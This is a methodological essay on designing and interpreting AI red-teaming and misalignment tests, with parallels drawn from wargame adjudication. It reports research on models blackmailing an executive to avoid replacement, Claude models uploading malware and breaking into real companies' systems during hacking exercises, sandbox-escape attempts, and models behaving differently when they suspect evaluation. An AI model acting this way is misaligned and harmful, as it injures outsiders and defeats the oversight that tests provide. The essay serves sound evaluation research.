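Downes-Martin and colleagues advise game designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the findings, but not to let those preconceptions drive the design. This is hard to do, because designers who achieve that consistency will often have let the preconceptions drive the design. An AI company that commissions a test of its own model and writes the testers' instructions puts the testers in much the same position.

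### How instructions change attack success

To measure how much the instructions matter in AI red-teaming, Feffer and colleagues first reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions differed. Four concern the text: how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, whether they give examples, and whether they define harm. The others are the testers' expertise, the system under attack and how testers reach it, the rules of conduct, the testers' role, the method of evaluation, the required format, the limits on time and other resources, whether testers work at the same time, and their incentives. Some instructions amounted to telling people to make the AI behave badly, while others came with a detailed classification of harms, so two exercises testing the same system for the same harm could have almost nothing in common.

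The researchers then ran an experiment with five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The broadest versions named only the kind of harm, the middle ones added a subtype, and the most specific also added one particular harm.

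One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them against five target models, with the same attack method and settings throughout. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate (%) | How the feature varied |
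|---|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Broad 18.3, middle 16.1, specific 17.3 | Researchers changed it deliberately |
| Length | Short 18.0, medium 14.9, long 19.2 | Researchers recorded it afterwards |
| Examples | With 21.7, without 14.4 | Researchers recorded it afterwards |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1, without 18.7 | Researchers recorded it afterwards |

The averages for detail hide quite different patterns, as the next table shows.

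| Kind of harm | Broad (%) | Middle (%) | Specific (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |

More detailed instructions helped attackers only with psychological harm, and only at the most specific level. Feffer and colleagues suggest that detail focuses the attacker on one subject, which is a disadvantage if the target model has strong safeguards there. On GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded targets, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3% did when they named a particular physical harm. A company that used only the specific instructions would have reported that the model was much safer.

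The findings on detail are the most trustworthy because the researchers assigned the level of detail. They did not assign length, examples or definitions. Whether a set of instructions contained examples or a definition depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from, and its length largely did too. Texts with examples might have worked better because of their tone, their structure or something else they had in common. The same problem applies to length, even though it was statistically the strongest predictor of success. Finding out what examples do would require adding them to a text and removing them again while changing nothing else.

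The large number of attacks also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All the attacks came from 45 sets of instructions, and attacks from the same set are likely to resemble one another. The statistical model allowed for differences between the original texts, the kinds of harm and the targets, but not between sets of instructions, so it probably overstates how certain the effects of length and detail are. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when a stronger, proprietary model did the attacking. The patterns are therefore less likely to be a fluke of one attacker, but this result does not separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the texts that contained them.

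The researchers also compared the effects of changing the kind of harm and changing the target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, close to the average in the experiment, the first change would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

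Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm to test for matters nearly as much as the choice of model. This is plausible, but the two figures are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five targets, all openly available models and three from the same developer. The proprietary model resisted more attacks when it was the target, so a more varied group of targets would probably have made the choice of target look more important. Choosing another kind of harm also changes the task as well as its wording. The original texts, which differed in wording but not in the harm they asked for, had a smaller remaining effect of about 1.16.

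The attackers were all language models. Human testers might ignore a definition that constrained a model, or copy an example so closely that they stopped thinking of their own attacks.

Even so, the study is useful for comparing two reports. If a company announces that the attack success rate has fallen from 19% to 15% with its new model, it should show that both tests used the same instructions, because the gap between long and medium-length instructions in this experiment was about that large.

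### Was a harmless path open?

When the target model plays itself in an invented job, the alternatives open to it are often the most important feature of the scenario. If every available action causes harm, the result shows only which harm the model chose, not whether it would have chosen a harmless option.

Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for a small hospital. At four o'clock it notices that an antibiotic three patients depend on will run out overnight. The supplier's last delivery leaves at five. Every order needs the chief pharmacist's electronic signature, and the agent happens to have access to the file that contains it.

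In the first version, the chief pharmacist is on a flight, nobody else may sign, and no other hospital has the drug. The agent can forge the signature or let the patients go without treatment. If it forges the signature in 80 of 100 runs, the developer can report that the agent will break a rule about authorisation in a medical emergency when it has no permitted way to get the medicine. That is worth knowing, but many conscientious people would do the same, and "AI forges signatures in 80% of tests" would be a misleading headline.

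The second version is identical except that a duty pharmacist may also sign, and answers messages within ten minutes. If the agent forges the signature in 3 of 100 runs of this version, the rate was high in the first version mainly because the agent had no permitted option. If it still forges the signature in 75, the developer has a much more serious problem, because the agent bypasses people who could have given approval. The developer could not tell these two agents apart by running only the first version.

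The harmless option has to work in practice. The agent must be able to find out about the duty pharmacist, and the program must reply when the agent contacts the pharmacist. If no reply comes, the second version turns into the first halfway through. The harmless option should also have a realistic drawback, such as a short wait, since almost any agent will take an obvious option that has no drawback.

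Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* shows why researchers sometimes deliberately remove a model's other options. Sixteen models each played an agent that managed a company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. The agent learned that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace the agent that day, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs.

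The researchers tried to make blackmail look like the only way for the agent to protect its goal. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic says this steered any misbehaviour towards one type of action, which made models easier to compare.

The scenario did leave the agent a harmless option, which was to accept its replacement and fail at its assigned goal. Other models often took it. With the same prompt, GPT-4o blackmailed Kyle in 15% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The study therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion that some models chose harm over failure, but not the broader claim that they would choose blackmail over talking to the board. Anthropic itself states that the models preferred ethical means when they had them.

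Anthropic also ran a control version in which the agent faced neither replacement nor a conflict over its goals, and no model misbehaved. This is good evidence that the threat or the conflict caused the blackmail. But the control removed the agent's reason to act, while the duty pharmacist in the hospital example leaves that reason in place and gives the agent a harmless way to act on it. Researchers need both kinds of comparison, because a model that is harmless without a motive may still ignore a permitted solution when it has a motive.

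In one scenario from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a customer wants a direct answer about privacy, but the agent's instructions are to send a link to the policy. Both options are defensible, so the researchers check whether the model decides consistently rather than marking either choice as wrong. They can then add information that makes everyone affected prefer the same option, and have the person in charge explicitly permit it. If the model still picks the other option, it has clearly made a mistake. This design lets the researchers distinguish a hard choice from a wrong one, which a single dramatic dilemma cannot do.

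### Realism and control

Simpler scenarios make it easier to change one thing at a time, but they leave out things that would affect a real decision. *Wargames as Data* (2023) calls this conflict the wargamer's trilemma, in which designers have to trade off realism, player engagement and the usefulness of the data for analysis.

 

The International Crisis War Game was designed mainly to be useful for analysis. Experts play a national security cabinet for three hours, and the researchers change particular features of the crisis to see how they affect the teams' decisions about nuclear weapons. The countries are fictional because players tend to caricature a situation that looks too much like the real world. The adversary follows a script, so every team faces the same second round whatever it did in the first, which makes the teams' decisions comparable. But *Wargames as Data* points out that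 the players' choices then have few consequences, unlike in a real crisis, and that this may make the players less engaged.

Simplifying a scenario may also bias the result. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis from the researcher Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted games produce more escalation because they hide the ethical costs of war. If Emery is right, leaving out casualties to simplify an experiment will also increase escalation. Researchers could test this by running the same crisis with and without a description of the victims.

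Anthropic's researchers handled the trade-off in two stages. They first had a model operate a real computer desktop and read the emails on screen, which was closer to how a company might use it. That setup was too cumbersome for hundreds of runs on many models, so they supplied the emails as text in the main experiments. This order makes sense because researchers can discover unexpected behaviour in a realistic scenario, then use a simpler one to find its cause. Researchers should still restore some of the realistic detail afterwards to check that the effect persists.

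### What a report should disclose

At a minimum, a report should give the players' instructions in full, including their goals, the moves they could and could not make, the time they had and what would happen if they did nothing. It should also list the events the organisers scripted. Downes-Martin and colleagues want the final report to include every assumption and the expert advice behind it. If somebody changes the game during play, Downes-Martin thinks the director has a duty to record who asked for the change and how it probably affected the results.

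Reports should also state how many scenarios the organisers tried before settling on the one they describe. Anthropic was openly searching for situations that would bring out harmful behaviour, and a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from zero to 12%. Searching like this is a good way to show that a behaviour can happen, but the rate in the scenario that worked is weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in situations that weren't chosen to produce it. Anthropic published its code, so other researchers can vary the scenario.

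Some organisers withhold their instructions because attackers could use them, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. Feffer and colleagues propose that anyone who cannot publish the text should at least describe it on their thirteen dimensions. A reader could then judge whether two exercises were roughly comparable, though not whether a particular sentence had skewed the result. When the findings inform a decision as serious as releasing a model, an outside reviewer should see the full text in confidence.

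## Whether a model behaves the same outside the fiction

Even a fully disclosed scenario leaves doubt about whether a target model that plays itself in an invented job would behave the same way in a real one. The model may have noticed that the company and its emails are fictional. A critic could then attribute bad behavior to playing along, or good behavior to knowing it was in a test.

### Three explanations of bad conduct

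In Anthropic's 2025 study, an email agent blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace it. Language models learn from large amounts of fiction, and an inbox that reveals a secret affair and a plan to replace the AI resembles the start of a thriller. The model may therefore have continued the story in the usual way, or done what the organisers seemed to want. It may instead have been pursuing the goal in its instructions, with blackmail as the most effective means available. Or it may have a tendency that would lead it to do the same to a real executive.

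More than one of these can be true. Following the story and pursuing the goal are possible causes of the behavior, while the claim about real use is a prediction. A model that continues stories could blackmail a real executive if the emails it read resembled a thriller, and a model that will do anything for its assigned goal could do so even if they didn't. Proving that a model was following a story therefore doesn't prove that it would be harmless in real use. The table lists changes researchers could make to tell the explanations apart.

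| Explanation | What to change | What should happen to the blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues a story | Keep the goal and the secret, but bury the secret in months of dull email | It becomes rare |
| The agent pursues its assigned goal | Take the goal away, or open a harmless way to reach it | It becomes rare |
| The agent would do it in real use | Give it strong reason to think the company is real | It stays about as common |

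In the dull version, researchers would have to check that the agent had read the email about the affair, since it can't use a secret it never found. The test of real use is the hardest to run, because nobody can ethically let a model blackmail a real person. As substitutes, researchers ask the model whether the scenario seems real, edit the evidence it sees, and occasionally learn from an accident.

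### Anthropic's blackmail study

Anthropic made some of these comparisons in *Agentic Misalignment*, using models that have since been superseded. Models from several developers had high blackmail rates: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

To test whether the agent's assigned goal explained the blackmail, the researchers removed the conflict over that goal. The company's plans now matched it, and the agent learned that its replacement would pursue it too. An agent acting only on that goal would have had no reason to resist replacement, but most models still blackmailed Kyle in a substantial share of runs. In another scenario, where the agent faced a conflict over its goal but no replacement, models leaked confidential documents to another company. The assigned goal was therefore enough to produce some harmful conduct, but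 it can't explain all of it. The rest could come from a tendency to resist replacement, or from a familiar plot about a machine that refuses to be switched off.

The researchers also prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of the runs where its output described it as a test. If the model had misbehaved because it saw the scenario as fiction, the rate should have been higher in the runs it described as a test.

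This is some evidence that the model would behave the same way in real use, but the researchers did not control what it believed. Opus 4 may have been more likely to call the situation real in runs where it was already inclined to act. Its statement may also not have reflected what drove its choice. Both rates are far below the 96% of the main experiment, so asking whether the situation was real probably made the model more careful, and a company that deploys an agent won't normally ask it that.

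### The critics' case

The best-known criticism of such research compares it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some researchers who trained chimpanzees to sign reported that the animals combined signs creatively, but later analysis suggested they were largely imitating their trainers or responding to cues. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find similar faults in research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. They argue that researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. They also object that many studies have no proper control condition.

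By this argument, Anthropic wrote the blackmail study's affair, threat and obstacles to other solutions, then described the model's response as if the model had motives of its own. Anthropic concedes part of this, warning in the study that placing so many important facts close together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. A model that follows this convention would use the affair because the scenario included it.

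The complaints about anecdotes and missing controls are less damaging here, because Anthropic ran the scenario many times on each model and included a control version. But that control removed most of the drama along with the motive, so it can't show whether a model is acting on a motive or following a plot. A better control would keep the drama and remove the motive, for example by having the agent discover the affair and a threat to somebody else's job.

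Another reply is that motives matter less than the critics suggest. If an agent with a real email account sends a blackmail message, the victim receives it whether the agent was scheming or imitating a thriller. That is a good reason not to give such an agent unsupervised access to email. But how often the problem would arise does depend on the cause. An agent that follows plots is most dangerous when real events resemble fiction, while one that pursues its goal regardless is dangerous whenever something blocks that goal.

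An experiment on much less dramatic conduct shows how much the set-up can alter a finding about a model's character. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had the model GLM-5.2 play a text adventure and declare how its quest had ended. A program held the true answer, so nobody had to judge the model's honesty. When the only verdicts available were "complete" and "unreachable", the model gave one of them in 38 of 40 games. When "incomplete" was added as a third option, on the same four maps, the model declared "complete" or "unreachable" in only 7 of 40. In a separate comparison, adding one sentence that explained how to win reduced false verdicts from 18 in 59 games to none in 58.

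Bronder's results on storytelling were less clear. The model declared the quest complete or unreachable in 15% of games with a plain narrator and 31% of games with a distinctive one. But the type of voice, from heroic saga to work log, did not have the effect Bronder predicted, and the voices also added text to the narrator's instructions. Bronder therefore treats the effect of a distinctive voice as a hypothesis. The experiment used one model in one invented world, so the numbers don't apply to blackmail, but a test of the story explanation should also check whether changing the drama changed something else.

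### Evaluation awareness can bias a finding either way

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion, correct or not, that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Covering the same research, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

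The 96% counts runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was in a test. It doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was, or whether it behaved differently when it did. Anthropic has a stricter measure, in which a judge model reviews evidence of the target's internal activity and decides whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that awareness may have biased the result but can't correct for it.

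Models may also be most likely to suspect they are being tested in the tests that matter most. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that this share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy and discovering unethical conduct. Many role-played tests consist almost entirely of such scenarios.

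The more familiar bias makes a model look too safe. Suppose a model has Opus 4's two blackmail rates, 55.1% when it thinks the scenario is real and 6.5% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of runs. Its overall rate would be 0.96 × 6.5 + 0.04 × 55.1, or about 8.4%. A developer who saw only that figure would underestimate the blackmail rate in real use by a factor of about 6.5.

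The opposite bias occurs when a model thinks that nobody can get hurt. It may then do things it would avoid in reality, such as launching a strike in a nuclear-crisis game. Human wargamers often do the same. The model's behavior probably depends on what kind of test it thinks it is in. If it suspects that someone is grading its conduct, it has a reason to behave well, but if it thinks the simulation measures its skill, it has a reason to do whatever wins. A single figure for evaluation awareness combines both suspicions.

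Good results are therefore as hard to interpret as bad ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of a research assistant in an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although two models often refused to do the work. In later UK AISI tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted sabotage. But every model the institute tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, and the institute could not rule out that this awareness had changed their behaviour. A model that can tell the difference when asked won't necessarily think about it while working, so this ability is a reason to doubt the good results but doesn't show that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

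### Simulations that turned out to be real

Accidents in the summer of 2026 provided evidence that researchers could not ethically have produced by experiment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of data. The prompts set out a fictional scenario and said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models with access.

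Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code while repeatedly calling its surroundings a simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

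Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one, and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. In the remaining incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then attacked an outsider's machine that it mistook for part of the exercise.

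Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude kept saying that the internet was simulated. By September it had changed its mind and admitted that it had inferred too much about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently tell the difference, but it explained the signs away while working on the task.

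The researchers then edited the records of three incidents and let each model continue from the edited version, to see what would have stopped it.

| Model | Change to the record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No significant change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the software by its planned route |
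| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Stopping fell from 5.5% of reruns to none |
| Research model | Its reasoning now began by saying the target was real | It stopped in every rerun |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Actions against the target went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | Actions against the target fell to 23% |
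| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | No further actions against the target |

Evidence that its target was real changed what Mythos 5 said more readily than what it did. Just before it committed to its plan, stronger evidence raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way. Only a flat statement that the host was real stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the software in 22% of reruns.

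These experiments come closer than the blackmail study to testing whether models act differently when they think a situation is real, because the researchers chose what evidence each model saw. But most of the earlier record stayed in place, so a model may have continued partly because it had already gone so far. Another weakness is that other Claude models simulated the computer's responses in longer reruns and graded the results. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the exact rates.

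### Can the conduct be dismissed as play?

The incidents show that "it thought it was only a game" is a poor excuse, because the model can be wrong. Mythos 5 entered a real security company's database, and its insistence that the company was simulated did nothing to protect the company. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real, and its mistake was about whether it had permission. A developer who had seen it attack a fictional company in a test and dismissed this as role-play would have been wrong about what it would do to a real one.

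A model can also bring habits from simulations into the real world. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments and thinks this may bias them towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 recognised that paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card could be financial misuse, but went ahead because it correctly believed it was in a sandbox. It excused such acts this way in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, and Anthropic did not find a definite cause for the model's behaviour in the incident, so a connection between the training and the incident is plausible but unproven.

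The records fit the goal explanation best. No model pursued anything beyond the exercise, tried to hide its actions or worked with other agents. When the researchers allowed the internal model to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing its target. This is the same check as adding a duty pharmacist to the hospital scenario, and it suggests that the model attacked outsiders largely because it had no accepted way to stop. A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

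The incidents do not confirm the blackmail study, because a tendency to break into the wrong computer during a hacking exercise is weak evidence of a tendency to blackmail a colleague. The incidents also provide little evidence about ordinary use, because the models had instructions to hack something and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in everyday work. That seems reasonable, although the company is judging its own product and its earlier tests had not revealed the problem.

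The rate depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic found the first three incidents in six of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. That figure does not measure the model's restraint, because in most of those runs it presumably had no reason to look for the internet. In a single challenge where UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

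UK AISI gave several models the same challenge and counted such real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were in Mythos 5's 43 runs and only one was in the other models' 79, so the scenario can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5's beliefs were less clear. When Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) in August, the institute's researchers did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

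### Newer models in a replica

Mythos 5's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests before release, described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic built a replica, an impossible capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet, and ran each model on it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The earlier tests missed this large difference because they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Evaluation awareness may also have contributed.

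The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5. In a related set of coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newer models improved less consistently when researchers had them continue from the original incident records. Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never did at the point where the internal model began attacking its neighbours.

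Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful in the replica, they had first said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, a flaw its designers acknowledge. Some of the harm may therefore be play that would stop on a real network. However, Mythos 5 had also concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. The automated auditor that ran the scenarios also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

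XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may more often realise they are in an evaluation. Anthropic has some direct evidence for the training explanation. It gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more practice at tasks where the right response is to accept failure. This version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of how badly a model argues its way past inconvenient evidence (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But those scores also came from simulated scenarios, so the training may only have made the model better at behaving well in simulations.

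Researchers could compare runs of the same task in which a model shows signs, in its written reasoning or internal activity, of suspecting that the scenario is fictional with runs in which it shows none. If Mythos 5.1 also holds back when it shows no suspicion, better training becomes the more likely explanation. This would depend on detecting suspicion reliably, and written reasoning is an uncertain guide. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching. A stronger check would use tasks from records of real work, change only what is needed to protect the people in them, and confirm that the model can't tell the copies from the originals.

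## Who decides what happened, and how

In Anthropic's reruns of its security incidents, the Claude models that simulated the computers and graded the results acted as adjudicators. An adjudicator's ruling on what an action achieves shapes every later move, and its score for a finished plan determines what the report says about that plan. Poor rulings can therefore produce a misleading finding even when the players and scenario are realistic.

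### Rules, judgement and mixtures of the two

In the 1820s, umpires in early Kriegsspiel settled each clash with tables and dice. Relying on the game director's judgement became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870 (Hanley 2017, *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*). One reason was that the tables were too slow for real operations, according to *Thumb on the scale*, a study of AI adjudicators (Epstein 2026).

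Current handbooks describe three methods of adjudication. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the outcome, as in chess. In free adjudication, the umpire uses professional judgement to decide. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result, which the lead adjudicator may change.

Rigid rules treat every player alike and give the same result each time the same situation arises. According to CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, they are also fast if the system works well, because no staff of referees has to analyse each move. But rules cover only what their author thought of. Wargaming course notes from OPAnalytics warn that designers may forget resupply, repairs and replacements, which hardly matter in a few hours of fighting but become very important over several days. A wrong rule also produces the same error every time it is applied, like the outdated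 night-flying rule in the RAND simulation.

An umpire who isn't bound by rules can rule on a move nobody expected, such as ChatGPT's invented legal zone in the Arctic game. But the outcome then depends on who is umpiring, and players have no rule to check it against. Semi-rigid adjudication is a compromise in which the umpire follows rules but can depart from them. If the umpire has to explain each departure, an observer can at least see when the umpire intervened and by how much.

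Organisers can also share the decision among several people. Epstein describes a method that the British wargame designer Tom Mouat recommends for games about high-level policy. Each person independently estimates an action's chance of success, and everyone reveals their estimates at once. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the group uses the median estimate, so one extreme guess can't swing the result. The organisers also record how far apart the estimates were, because disagreement among experts is useful information.

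Tests of AI models use the same methods, usually without naming them.

| Method | In a wargame | In a test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Tables and dice settle the outcome | A program applies a fixed scoring rule |
| Semi-rigid | The umpire may adjust what the rules give | A judge model may adjust a rubric's score within limits and must give a reason |
| Free | The umpire decides | A judge model gives the score it thinks right |
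| Panel | The median of several estimates decides | Several judge models score the output and their scores are combined |

In the most common set-up, a judge model reads a rubric and chooses a score. Epstein considers this closest to free adjudication, even though a rubric looks like a set of rules. A judge told to "score 7 or more if the answer gives meaningful help to an attacker" still has to decide what counts as meaningful.

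Wargamers have not settled which method is best. The U.S. Naval War College held a research forum on approaches to adjudication as recently as February 2022.

### The adjudicator as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that adjudicators are a game's dominant players, not the neutral officials organisers usually take them to be. When a player attempts an action, the adjudicator decides whether it worked, what the player lost in the attempt and what the other players hear about it. Everyone then bases their next decision on the adjudicator's account.

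Downes-Martin thinks the usual methods fail when a game explores a new problem for which we have little experience or data, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. Unlike an umpire ruling on a tank battle, who can draw on many real ones, an umpire ruling on whether a rogue AI could hide copies of itself has to rely mostly on assumptions. The players do too, so they can't correct the ruling.

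The remedy is to study adjudicators in the same way as players, by recording what they decide and analysing why. Downes-Martin also wants analysts to collect players' reasoning, instead of treating their decisions as the main result. This makes sense if the adjudicator is dominant, because a player's decision is partly a response to earlier rulings. For example, if a player surrenders after an umpire wrongly rules that the fleet has been sunk, the analyst learns little about when real commanders surrender.

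The argument also applies to rigid rules, because they give the dominant role to whoever wrote them. In Payne's nuclear games, the scoring favoured escalation without an umpire having to intervene. But a reader can inspect a published rule and object to it before play, whereas an umpire's habits become visible only afterwards, and only if somebody kept a record.

Often nobody decides what happened in a game. Weuve and colleagues call one common failure the "hand wave", in which events break the game's own rules because the umpires lost track of their assumptions. They recommend writing down the main assumptions behind each ruling. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, illustrates what can happen otherwise with a 2001 exercise run by US Joint Forces Command. The controllers, known as the white cell, told the Red commander, Paul Van Riper, that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his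 deeply buried ballistic missiles. The Blue commander had never known where the missiles were, but the controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concepts, even though the controllers had assumed this particular result.

### The Midway games of 1942

The best-known story of a reversed ruling is about the war games Japan's navy held before it attacked Midway in June 1942 and lost four carriers. In the version in the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002), several Japanese carriers were sunk in the game, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings because they did not want to offend their superiors.

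The memoir by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, is more detailed and differs on an important point. In it, a superior overruled the umpire, who had not backed down to spare anyone's feelings. Okumiya was umpiring the game when American bombers based on Midway attacked the fleet. His dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, so only *Kaga* sank. *Kaga* then reappeared in the next game, about operations in the South Pacific.

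It is debatable whether Ugaki was wrong. In the real battle, bombers based on Midway did not hit a single carrier, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Three hits was therefore a better estimate than nine, and the game was a less accurate forecast than the story suggests. The evidence is also weak because it comes from men writing after a famous defeat, and historians have found Fuchida unreliable about other parts of the battle.

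Bringing *Kaga* back is harder to criticise than it sounds, since the next game covered a different operation and needed a fleet. But the planners apparently failed to treat the loss as a warning, whatever had caused it, and ask how the operation would continue with one carrier gone.

### Overruling the result in Millennium Challenge

Millennium Challenge 2002 is much better documented. Van Riper, who commanded Red again, set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of the document in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The document is one side's account, but the command's own final report confirms his most serious charge.

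Red struck first, firing missiles from land, ships and aircraft and sending in swarms of explosive speedboats. Sources disagree about the damage. Zenko says that 19 ships sank, including the carrier, while the news site OODA Loop describes an attack on a fleet of only 16. Van Riper's report gives two conflicting sets of losses. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface warfare judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships, but the controllers ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships.

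Someone found that the software had wrongly prevented Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the expert removed every hit by such a missile, the expert's figure for losses fell by only one ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers had instead worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

The organisers did have a reason to continue, because paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a live landing in a 36-hour window. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, had the white cell refloat the ships, and told Zenko that he had little choice. But he could have kept the landing without changing the result of the attack if the controllers had recorded the fleet as lost, ended the first game there, and started a second one with a new fleet. Similarly, a company that patches a model halfway through a red-teaming exercise can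 reasonably carry on testing, but it should still count the attack that led to the patch as a success.

The controllers later restricted Red in many other ways. The table lists four of these restrictions, with the reasons Van Riper says he received.

| What the controllers decided | Reason they gave |
|---|---|
| Red could not start significant attacks at night | Blue had too few support staff to play around the clock |
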